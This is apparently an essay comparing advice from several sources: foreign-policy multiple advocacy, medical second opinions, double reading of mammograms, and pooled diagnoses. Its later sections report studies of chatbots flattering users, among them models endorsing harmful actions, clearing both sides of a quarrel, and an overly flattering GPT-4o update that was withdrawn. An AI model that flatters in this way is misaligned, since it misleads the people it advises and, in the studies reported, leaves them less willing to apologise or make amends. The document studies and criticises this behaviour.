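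Thirty years after his original article, George reviewed multiple advocacy with Eric Stern in *Presidential Studies Quarterly*. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors, although George was assessing a system he had invented. The review also found that presidents had applied the system unevenly, which made it difficult to evaluate. A president who invites debate on one issue and avoids it on another probably has reasons for doing so, and those reasons may also affect the outcome.

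Some broader evidence supports this. Haney reports that Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth compared American foreign-policy crises and found that decisions with more defects in the process were more likely to lead to failure. Their study covered many kinds of defects, not just missing advocates. Researchers who know how a crisis ended may also see defects more readily if it ended badly.

### When hearing several advocates helps

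The cases suggest that advocates are most useful when they have separate sources of information. Johnson's advisers on the Dominican Republic could have debated at length and still relied on reports from one embassy, much as two chatbots can both reason carefully and still rely on one person's account of a quarrel. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed strongly, but better information would have improved their debate more than another opinion would.

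It also helps if the advocates want different things. George discusses an experiment in which Joseph Bower had 58 committees of three business students decide on investments. Members had the same goals in some committees and different goals in others. George thought conflicting goals were useful for working on a problem, but severe conflict can keep a group from agreeing. He suggested that a leader who decides after hearing the discussion might keep the benefit without needing everyone to agree. Bower's experiment could not confirm this because it tested only majority and unanimous votes.

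Even with a leader in charge, there can be too much disagreement. Kowert's *Groupthink or Deadlock* argues that too much advice can paralyze policy, depending on the leader's style. Mintz and Wayne's *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* lists conflict, confusion and leaks among the symptoms of a group whose members see a problem in too many different ways. Debate also takes time, which is scarce in the crises where presidents most need it. Renshon and Renshon's *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2008) describes an experiment in which two groups had equal time for a task, but the researchers hinted to one that it would have to hurry. That group came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about the consequences.

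A dissenter with comparable resources can develop an alternative, but the leader does not have to consider it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell had serious reservations, and two prominent advisers to the president's father objected in public. President George W. Bush overcame their resistance, which Pfiffner attributes largely to his political will and skill. Andrew Rudalevige, writing in the same journal issue, concluded that Bush's advisory system was better at presenting a united front than at giving him the full range of information about the war.

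George's system therefore depends on a leader who will keep listening to unwelcome advice. Mitchell doubts that every president can adapt to a system that does not suit the way they think. Moens wanted presidents to insist that all their advisers' policy debates come to them and that every option get a fair hearing. But presidents generally seek advice from fewer and fewer people as their time in office goes on, according to research by William Newmann that Haney summarizes.

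## Second opinions in medicine

Medicine offers better evidence than Johnson's decision in 1965. Many patients see more than one doctor, and a biopsy or the course of the illness may later show who was right, whereas we can't know what Johnson would have decided with a stronger advocate. Doctors' mistakes usually have little to do with flattery, but a doctor, like a chatbot, can be wrong about the same cases as a colleague or about different ones.

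### How often a second doctor disagrees

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care providers had referred to its general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis confirmed the original in 12% of cases, refined or redefined it in 66%, and was completely different in 21%.

Patients who seek a second opinion on their own initiative seem to hear less disagreement. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of such patients. In two of them, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. Doctors may also agree on the diagnosis but not on the treatment. In a study of lung cancer, the second opinion differed on the diagnosis for 9% of patients and on the treatment for 37%.

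How often a second opinion agrees with the first varies widely between studies. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review, includes one study in which the two opinions agreed on the diagnosis for 53% of patients and another in which they agreed for 96%. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* describes a program in which most patients had trouble with a knee, hip, shoulder or spine. Independent specialists confirmed only a third of the original treatment recommendations.

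### Why a new diagnosis may not be a better one

The Mayo researchers measured diagnostic error as the difference between the referring diagnosis and the final one, which assumes that the later diagnosis is correct. It often will be, because a doctor who sees the patient later can order further tests, knows what the first doctor ruled out, and may have watched the illness develop. But the first doctor might have reached the same conclusion with the same information, so a changed diagnosis doesn't show that a separate judgment caused the change.

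The Mayo result does not mean that one in five of all diagnoses is wrong, because primary care providers tend to refer the patients who puzzle them. Patients who arrange their own second opinions are also unusual. They often doubt what their first doctor told them, and Greenfield and colleagues found that they tend to be better educated and better off than other patients.

To find out whether second opinions help, researchers would need to compare patients who got one with similar patients who did not, and follow both groups. None of the 33 studies in the review had such a control group, and few tracked what happened to the patients. Many measured patient satisfaction instead. Most patients were satisfied, but in one group of neurology patients the extra satisfaction was gone two years later.

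*Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) did look at later symptoms, in 173 patients at a hospital in Utrecht where the second doctors had much the same expertise and equipment as the first. Only 13% received a new diagnosis, although 56% received a new or changed treatment. The main complaint improved or went away in 28%. Some of these patients would presumably have recovered anyway, and without a control group we can't tell how many.

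In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) had specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, review 120 of the center's second opinions and estimate the effect on a typical patient. The reviewers expected 42 patients to benefit, 76 to see no effect, and two to be worse off. One of those two had a tumor that bled while treatment was delayed for the second opinion. Most of the expected benefit came from gentler treatment. Of the 42 patients, 21 would have less surgery or none, while six would have more.

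Two specialists separately judged whether the treatment in each case had changed in a way that mattered, and they agreed almost perfectly. But both worked at the hospital whose advice they were assessing, and Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have agreed because doctors there practice in similar ways.

### Reading mammograms without seeing the first decision

Breast screening comes closer to isolating the value of independence, because two readers look at the same images. Each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader can see the first reader's decision in some screening centers but is "blinded" to it in others.

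*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women screened in England. When readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the final decision, a step called arbitration.

| Outcome | Second reader could see the first decision | Second reader was blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader also recalls, if the first did (woman's first screening) | 74.7% | 69.8% |
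| Women recalled after arbitration | 4.16% | 3.96% |
| Women found to have cancer | 0.86% | 0.88% |
| Recalled women who had cancer (predictive value) | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Second readers who could see that the first reader had recalled a woman were more likely to recall her too. But when the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second recalled about 2.3% of women, whether or not the first reader's decision was visible. A reader may find it harder to dismiss a colleague's suspicion than to raise a new one.

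When the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case can bypass arbitration. If the second reader had disagreed, someone else would have looked at the images and might have spared her further tests. When second readers were blinded to the first reader's decision, about two fewer women per thousand were recalled, with no clear change in the number of cancers found.

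Cooper and colleagues did not randomly assign centers to blinded or unblinded second reading, so other differences between centers may explain part of the result. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. Perhaps the centers that used blinding had more experienced readers. However, the six centers that used both methods also had lower recall rates with blinding.

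The effect of blinding also depends on how a program handles disagreements between readers. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues in a Dutch program that had no arbitration and recalled every woman whose images either reader found suspicious. Blinding raised the share of cancers that screening caught from about 76% to 83%, but it also raised recalls from 2.9% to 3.3% of women and produced more false alarms, because every additional disagreement led to a recall.

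*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what a blinded second reader added in the same kind of program. In 99,013 Dutch mammograms, the first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The second reading found 13% more cancers and caused 23% more false alarms. It caused six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with just under four for each cancer the first readers found.

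The invasive tumors that only the second reader caught were more often low-grade, and a few might never have harmed the patient. Coolen and colleagues also note that the first readers knew a colleague would check the same images, so they may have read them differently than they would have alone.

Even blinded readers tend to miss the same cancers. In this series, 866 women had a cancer that was found through screening or appeared before their next screening was due. The first readers recalled 616 of them and missed 250. If the second readers had been just as good at finding cancers and their errors had been unrelated to the first readers' errors, they would have caught about 178 of those 250, but they caught 82. Some of the missed tumors were probably invisible on the images or had not yet formed. Both readers could also see whether the technician who took the images would have recalled the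 woman, which may have influenced them both.

### When most pathologists make the same error

Second opinions on skin biopsies show that an error can be too common for a vote to correct. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) reports how 187 American pathologists classified biopsies of moles and melanomas. Each saw 48 of the 240 biopsies and sorted them into five categories, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas, without seeing anyone else's answers.

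The researchers then simulated second opinions by combining these answers in groups of three. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis was final. If the two disagreed, the researchers used the majority diagnosis of all three, or the middle diagnosis if all three differed. They compared the results with a reference diagnosis that three experienced pathologists had agreed on.

When every biopsy received a second opinion, over-diagnosis (a more severe diagnosis than the reference) fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, while under-diagnosis stayed almost the same, at 41.6% before and 41.7% after. These rates are much higher than a patient should expect in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose many difficult biopsies.

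A vote tends to remove errors that a minority of advisers make and to reinforce those that most of them make. The results for separate categories follow this pattern. Single pathologists under-diagnosed 62.8% of moderately abnormal moles, and second opinions raised this to 65.8%. They under-diagnosed 27.9% of the thicker melanomas, and second opinions lowered this to 26.0%. Across all the biopsies, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

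Piepkorn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to subjective thresholds, because features such as a mole's symmetry or the abnormality of its cells vary continuously and each pathologist has to decide how much is too much. They did not test whether the pathologists shared a bias. But if the thresholds had been scattered evenly around the reference, we would expect similar numbers of errors in both directions. In the three middle categories, where a pathologist could err either way, under-diagnosis was at least five times as common as over-diagnosis, so a shared lean towards milder diagnoses seems a likely explanation for much of the result.

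However, that lean is relative to the three experts, who may have been too quick to make severe diagnoses. If so, some of the apparent under-diagnoses were correct. We can't tell from the comparison which group had the better threshold.

Piepkorn and colleagues also simulated a rule under which only a first diagnosis of invasive melanoma triggered a second opinion. Laboratories do require second opinions more often for severe diagnoses. Under-diagnosis of thin invasive melanomas rose from 48.1% to 57.4%, because a second opinion could downgrade a severe diagnosis but could not correct one that was too mild. Someone who consults a second adviser only after hearing bad news creates a similar bias, even if both advisers are impartial.

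### Pooling the diagnoses of several doctors

The results are more encouraging when most doctors are close to the right diagnosis and make different mistakes. The Human Diagnosis Project is an online platform where doctors and medical students solve teaching cases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 of its cases to test the effect of pooling independent answers in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*.

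Each participant submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to a participant's first choice, half a point to the second, and a third of a point to the third, then added up the points across the group. They counted an answer as correct if the three highest-scoring diagnoses included one that the case's author had intended. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. Groups of two were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than individuals, and groups of five were 17.8 points more accurate. Adding one doctor therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from adding eight.

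Pooling even made up for a lack of specialist training. On 166 cases, individual doctors who specialized in the relevant field were right 66.3% of the time, while pairs of non-specialists were right 77.7% of the time. But the specialists did only slightly better than individual non-specialists, who were right 63.9% of the time.

Unlike real patients, teaching cases come with an intended answer and a tidy summary of the evidence. Nearly 80% of the participants were also trainees or students. A list of three possible diagnoses is more likely to include the right one than a single diagnosis is. When only the group's top diagnosis counted, groups of nine participants were right 70.3% of the time.

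Pooling has helped with medical images too. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining radiologists' independent readings of mammograms detected more cancers than single radiologists. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, non-experts looking at pictures of skin lesions were right 58.6% of the time individually. Groups of eight were right 68.5% of the time, which matched the average expert.

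Pooling diagnoses from general practitioners (GPs) can also reduce accuracy. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) used answers from two earlier experiments to simulate groups of GPs and took each group's most common diagnosis. In the first experiment, 260 British GPs diagnosed nine written cases, and pooling improved accuracy in eight. In the second, 30 GPs interviewed actors playing patients. Pooling improved accuracy on average but reduced it in five of the 12 cases diagnosed without software support.

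The cases with actors were harder. Individual GPs got 48% of them right, compared with 63% of the written cases, and this lower accuracy makes a wrong diagnosis more likely to win the vote. Blanchard and colleagues also found that it matters whether doctors make the same mistakes. If 40% of doctors choose the right diagnosis, it can still win when the others are split among several wrong ones, but it will usually lose when the other 60% all choose the same wrong one.

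In some conditions the GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses from a computer program early in the consultation. With the list, pooling reduced accuracy in only two of the 12 actor cases. The shared list raised individual accuracy to 57%, though it may also have made the doctors' errors somewhat more alike. Combining the list with pooling gave the best results in both experiments.

### What makes a second opinion worth having

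A second doctor needs the patient's scans and test results but may not need the first doctor's conclusion. In an experiment reported by *ISRAEL21c*, orthopedic surgeons and neurologists considered hypothetical patients for whom there was no clearly right treatment. Some knew what the first doctor had recommended, while others knew only that there had been a recommendation. The researchers concluded that the first opinion may influence the second. Withholding the scans and test results as well would be wasteful. In Utrecht, 89% of the standard blood tests done during second opinions repeated earlier ones, even though no one was trying to withhold information from the second doctor.

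A second opinion can change a diagnosis through new information or a more expert reading of existing information. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, reviewers expected 42 patients to benefit from a second opinion, and 13 of them had a meaningful change in diagnosis. Nine of these changes came from specialists reinterpreting existing scans or test results, and four came from a new biopsy or a physical examination. The remaining 29 patients kept their diagnosis but received different treatment advice, so the second doctors' knowledge of the options probably mattered more than any new finding.

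Expertise also helped with the skin biopsies, where extra opinions from general pathologists had done little. When general pathologists gave all three opinions, they under-diagnosed 47.1% of biopsies, about as many as a general pathologist working alone. When pathologists with special training in skin disease gave the second and third opinions, the rate fell to 37.4%. A single specialist did about as well as this mixed panel, with an overall error rate of 40.5% compared with 40.7%, so a patient who could go straight to the specialist would have gained almost nothing from the general pathologist's opinion. A panel of three specialists lowered the overall error rate to 36.7%.

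Seniority and confidence are less reliable guides to whose opinion to trust. Blanchard and colleagues found that following the most experienced GP in a group generally made diagnoses worse. Following the most confident one helped only slightly with the written cases and not at all with the actors playing patients. Specialist training predicted accuracy among the pathologists, but years in practice did not predict it among the GPs.

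Even two good, independent opinions can leave a patient unsure what to do. English screening centers send disagreements to arbitration, but a patient who hears two different recommendations about an operation usually has to choose between them. One of the German doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* worried that "the patient cannot judge who is right". The patient can ask each doctor to explain the difference. If the doctors disagree about what a scan shows, a specialist in reading such scans may be able to settle it. If they agree about the scan but weigh the risks of surgery differently, the patient's priorities may matter more than a third opinion.

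## One flattering model advising millions of people

Someone who asks only one chatbot about a quarrel never learns whether another adviser would have objected, while a patient whose two doctors disagree at least knows that the question is open.

### How many people ask chatbots for advice

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for personal advice or support vary. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". It also cites a survey in which nearly half of Americans under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, but that survey, by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, covered only single people. The Pew Research Center found that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional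 support or guidance, according to *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The two figures for teenagers probably differ in large part because of wording, since a "serious conversation" could be about almost anything.

Nearly one person in five in Britain turns to AI for personal advice, according to a 2025 Ipsos survey cited in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). That figure counts people who use any chatbot. The advice they get has more in common when more of them use the same model, or models that behave alike.

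### Eleven models compared with human advisers

The study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science*, comes from much of the Stanford team that built the ELEPHANT benchmark. It tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen on three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for general advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements in which people described doing or planning something potentially harmful.

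The main measure was how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. For the advice requests and the harmful statements, GPT-4o judged the replies, and the rate excluded those that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) breaks these two results down by model. The last column of the table comes from a test in ELEPHANT that gave each of the same 11 models both sides of a conflict.

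| Adviser | Endorses the user, general advice | Endorses the user, harmful actions | Clears both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 39% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 59% | 68% |
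| Average of all 11 models | 87% | 47% | 48% |

The study's best-known figure, that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats it as "49 percent more likely". On general advice, the models endorsed users 87% of the time and human advisers 39%, a gap of 48 points, so the models did so more than twice as often. A 49% increase would have raised the rate from 39% to only 58%. Stanford's summary indicates that the 49% figure is an average over the general advice and the Reddit posts.

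Most replies took no clear position. By the preprint's numbers, the human advisers openly endorsed the user in 12% of all replies to the general requests and openly disapproved in 19%. GPT-4o endorsed the user in 19% and disapproved in 2%. No model disapproved in more than about 7% of its replies. Qwen and Mistral-7B endorsed users about as rarely as the human advisers did but objected far less often. The lack of objections matters because, when an adviser approves easily, an objection is usually more informative than approval.

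The human advisers in this comparison were mostly strangers online. Only 39 of the 3,027 requests came with a professional columnist's answer, and the rest came with a highly rated Reddit reply. Maier and colleagues argue that being argumentative is the norm on Reddit, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more models flatter than people do. A friend might well object less than a stranger who will never meet the asker. Cheng and colleagues got similar results for the Reddit conflicts when they used the judgments of paid online workers, who were also strangers to the asker.

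For the posts whose authors were in the wrong, the human rate is zero by design, because the researchers chose posts where readers had already ruled against the author. The models cleared the author in 51% of these cases on average when forced to give a one-word verdict, and in 56% when they could answer freely. One person had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging on a tree branch. The top human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home from parks without bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

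The models differed much more on harmful actions, where their endorsement rates ranged from 22% to 71%, than on general advice, where the rates ranged from 77% to 94%. Someone who plans to forge a supervisor's signature is therefore more likely to hear an objection from some models than from others, although we can't tell from the rates alone whether two models endorse the same plans. GPT-5's 57% rate for harmful actions is based on a small part of its output, because it took no clear position on 92% of the harmful statements.

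The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025. Developers have since released newer models, so the results are better evidence of widespread flattery across companies than of which current assistant flatters least.

### How people respond to flattering advice

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts describing behavior that readers had judged to be wrong. In one post, a husband had shared the news of his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply that either cleared or faulted them. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as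 either reasonable or unreasonable.

Participants who got the flattering replies felt more in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and about 1.0 point in the experiment with real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points in the same three experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

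Participants still rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the adviser that gave them. In one experiment, the researchers described the same AI-written reply as coming from either an AI or a person. Participants trusted it more when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not significantly affect how much the flattery changed their views of the conflict.

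These experiments had no neutral adviser because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user told it. They also deliberately chose kinds of conflict in which either party might have a good case, so the difference between the two groups combines the effects of undeserved approval and undeserved criticism. The experiments show that a chatbot's verdict can influence people, but not how people who consult a flattering chatbot would compare with people who consult nobody.

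The experiments measured intentions immediately after a short exchange of eight rounds. Scientific American quotes Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, who has found that flattery tends to get worse as a conversation continues. If so, the experiments may understate how much flattery regular users hear.

One likely reason for the effect is that the flattering chatbot said little about the other person in the conflict. It asked the user to consider that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues. The critical chatbot asked much more often.

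### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues described 1,591 conflicts to each model, once from each party's point of view. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. A model that tossed a coin for every verdict would do so in 25%. Claude and Gemini did so in only 15%, but a low score doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that always blamed both parties would score zero.

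When the models could write more than a verdict, they accepted both parties' framing of the story in 76% of conflicts. Even GPT-5, which cleared both sides in only 22% of conflicts, accepted both framings in 81%. A person may not be told "you are right" and still hear nothing that challenges their account.

Some of the measured flattery comes from the way GPT-4o rewrote the stories from the other party's point of view. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang checked the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate of flattery by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, cleared both parties in 49% of conflicts, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

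Suppose that one model advises both parties in 100 quarrels, and in 48 of them it tells both parties they did nothing wrong. If a pollster asked those 96 people who was right, each would name themselves, so opinion on every quarrel would be evenly divided, as it was before anyone consulted the model. The poll would not show that they all had the same adviser. But a sister or a colleague might have raised objections that these people did not hear from the model, because it agreed with both sides.

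A flattering model that everyone consults can therefore leave a society with as much disagreement as before, even though each person gets advice that agrees with them. Researchers who look only for converging opinions would miss this. Quarrels might also last longer, because flattery made people less willing to apologize in the *Science* experiments, and a shared model would flatter both sides. However, the study did not test what happens when both people in the same conflict receive advice.

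### The same answer for everyone

On other questions, models do give everyone much the same answer. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked several leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein.

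These answers are all correct, and a student who wants one proof may be best served by the standard one. But when many students ask, they all get the same proof and lose the chance to learn different ones from each other. Kirsten and colleagues found that asking for alternatives recovers some of the missing variety but leaves a substantial gap.

This narrowness can also affect which solutions to a public problem people hear about. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for solutions to climate change using 64 differently worded prompts. They compared eight families of models before and after the later stages of training to see which solutions gained or lost prominence. A model trained specifically for climate questions helped preserve a broader range. The paper also cites Wright and colleagues, who found that 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than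 basic web searches.

A model can flatter people while giving them all the same advice. If two sisters fall out, it might tell each that she is right and suggest that she "set a boundary".

A company can also make everyone's adviser more flattering at once, which doesn't happen with people's friends. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it the same month. Scientific American reports that the company acknowledged some versions of the model had been "overly flattering or agreeable". Such a sudden change is easy to notice, though, and the company can reverse it for all users at once. Ordinary flattery is harder to notice. The Stanford tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update, and it already endorsed the user in 91% of the general advice replies that took a clear position, so withdrawing the update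 probably left most of that flattery in place.

### When people like the advice but don't act on it

People may enjoy flattering advice without changing what they do. Maier and colleagues tested this with a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without advice.

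Participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. The AI was also more flattering, affirming what the participant wanted to do, openly or implicitly, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

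The experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter across a population. Based on the reported statistics, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate, and point out that even small effects could add up when so many people use the same systems.

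The human advisers were also a weak substitute for friends. They were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. The human advisers challenged the participant outright in only 3% of conversations and the AI never did, so replacing them with the AI could remove little dissent.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. If it had pushed everyone toward that split, donations might have risen a great deal. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it came to resemble the participants by accommodating their views.

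We might therefore expect a flattering adviser to leave people's decisions unchanged. Someone who wants to give £20 and hears that £20 is a thoughtful choice will probably give £20. The donation experiment and the Stanford experiments are compatible if flattery mostly strengthens what people already intend. In the Stanford experiments, half of the participants heard criticism, which allowed a difference to appear between them and the flattered half.

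### People who had no candid adviser

A flattering model shared by millions does less harm to people who already heard little criticism. Some have nobody to ask, while others have friends who always take their side, or employees like Prendergast's yes-men. A chatbot that objects half the time would be an improvement for a manager whose staff never object. Maier and colleagues cite research by Luo and colleagues showing that human advice, too, often follows what the person asking already thinks.

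How much of an improvement depends on how candid the person's friends are and whether the chatbot replaces them. Suppose that someone is in the wrong and that the chatbot would object in 49% of such cases, as the models did on average with the Reddit posts. If all the advisers err independently, the chance of hearing at least one objection is as follows:

| Whom the person asks | Friends who each object 20% of the time | Friends who each object 40% of the time |
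|---|---|---|
| Two friends | 36% | 64% |
| The chatbot alone | 49% | 49% |
| Two friends and the chatbot | 67% | 82% |

Adding the chatbot helps in both cases, but replacing the friends with it helps only the person whose friends rarely object. The real gain from adding it would be smaller, because each person would tell all three advisers the same one-sided story.

Researchers have more evidence about what people say they would do than about whether chatbots replace friends. The survey of teenagers asked about talking to an AI instead of a person, and participants in the Stanford experiments wanted to return to the adviser that flattered them. Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that she sees a "huge risk" of people defaulting to models. To measure replacement, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record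 whom else they consulted.

### A simulated community with one adviser

Simulations let researchers compare communities that differ only in whether they share an adviser. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 researchers all trying to solve the same problem, with the search for a drug as the running example. Each researcher's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions. An AI can advise on the ten computational decisions, such as which machine-learning method to use, but not on the other ten, which concern matters such as trials with patients.

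In the main version of the simulation, how well each decision works depends on nine of the others. In every round, a researcher has a 10% chance of looking for a more successful colleague to copy. Otherwise the researcher either tries changing one decision within their own specialty or asks the AI. The AI recommends to everyone who asks the ten computational decisions of whoever is doing best at that moment. Researchers adopt a recommendation only if it improves their own result.

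Whether this adviser helped depended first on how separable the two halves of the problem were. Ten things influence how well a decision works, including the decision itself. When at least eight of the ten were in the same half, low to moderate use of the AI improved the community's final average result. When seven or fewer were, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. A computational method that suits the leading researcher's trials, for example, may not suit anyone else's.

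The AI reduced the variety of strategies by about 25% on average. Researchers sometimes converged on something better, but the community could also settle too early on the best strategy found so far. Researchers also wasted turns on recommendations that didn't fit their work, when they could have been exploring.

The AI was also more useful when researchers could explore less on their own. Communities with the AI made faster early progress whatever their researchers' range of expertise. Those whose researchers could each explore only five of the 20 decisions alone kept a small advantage at the end, but when each could explore 15, the early gains often turned into losses.

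Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two changes to the AI. In the first, it copied a random researcher from the top 10% instead of always copying the best one. This helped only when the problem was easy to divide. In the second, it told each researcher which single computational decision to change, given everything else that researcher was doing. This helped across a much wider range of problems and, when researchers used the AI sparingly, kept at least as much variety as there was without AI.

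In this simulation, "personalized" advice fits the researcher's problem, whereas a flattering assistant fits its advice to the researcher's opinion, which can have the opposite effect. The simulated researchers are also protected from bad advice because they can tell whether a recommendation works before they adopt it, which people who ask about a quarrel or a business plan usually can't do.

The simulation did not include a flattering AI, but its rules suggest what one would do. An AI that approved of whatever each researcher was already doing would change no decisions, and each question to it would use up a turn. The researchers would pursue different strategies for longer, so the community would look diverse, but it would improve more slowly.

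## How often models from different companies make the same mistakes

People who distrust one company's chatbot can ask another company's, but the two may be wrong about the same things. Researchers have measured this overlap mostly on questions with a known answer, so there is much better evidence about factual mistakes than about flattery.

### How to measure shared mistakes

Two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never make the same mistake, so researchers look only at the errors.

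One common measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. This rate means little without the rate expected by chance, which depends on the number of options. On a question with four options, three are wrong, so two models choosing among the wrong options at random would match a third of the time. With ten options, they would match a ninth of the time.

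The error correlation instead measures whether models get the same questions wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about nine questions (30% of 30), which gives a correlation of zero. If both are wrong on 17, the correlation is (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.38.

For yes-or-no verdicts, only the error correlation is useful, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. If the right verdict is that the asker was at fault, for example, the only wrong verdict is that the asker was not.

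### The same wrong answers on exam questions

Kim and colleagues, who also ran the hiring simulation, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. On a harder set from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In both sets, at least 97% of pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than chance.

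Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, but on Helm, accuracy was more strongly associated with shared mistakes. Being from the same company was associated with about two points more agreement on wrong answers, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with five to six points more. Someone who consults the two best chatbots may therefore be choosing a pair with unusually similar errors. This could be partly because good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on misleading questions and questions with a faulty answer key.

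Models sold under different brand names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

### Panels of nine and 21 models

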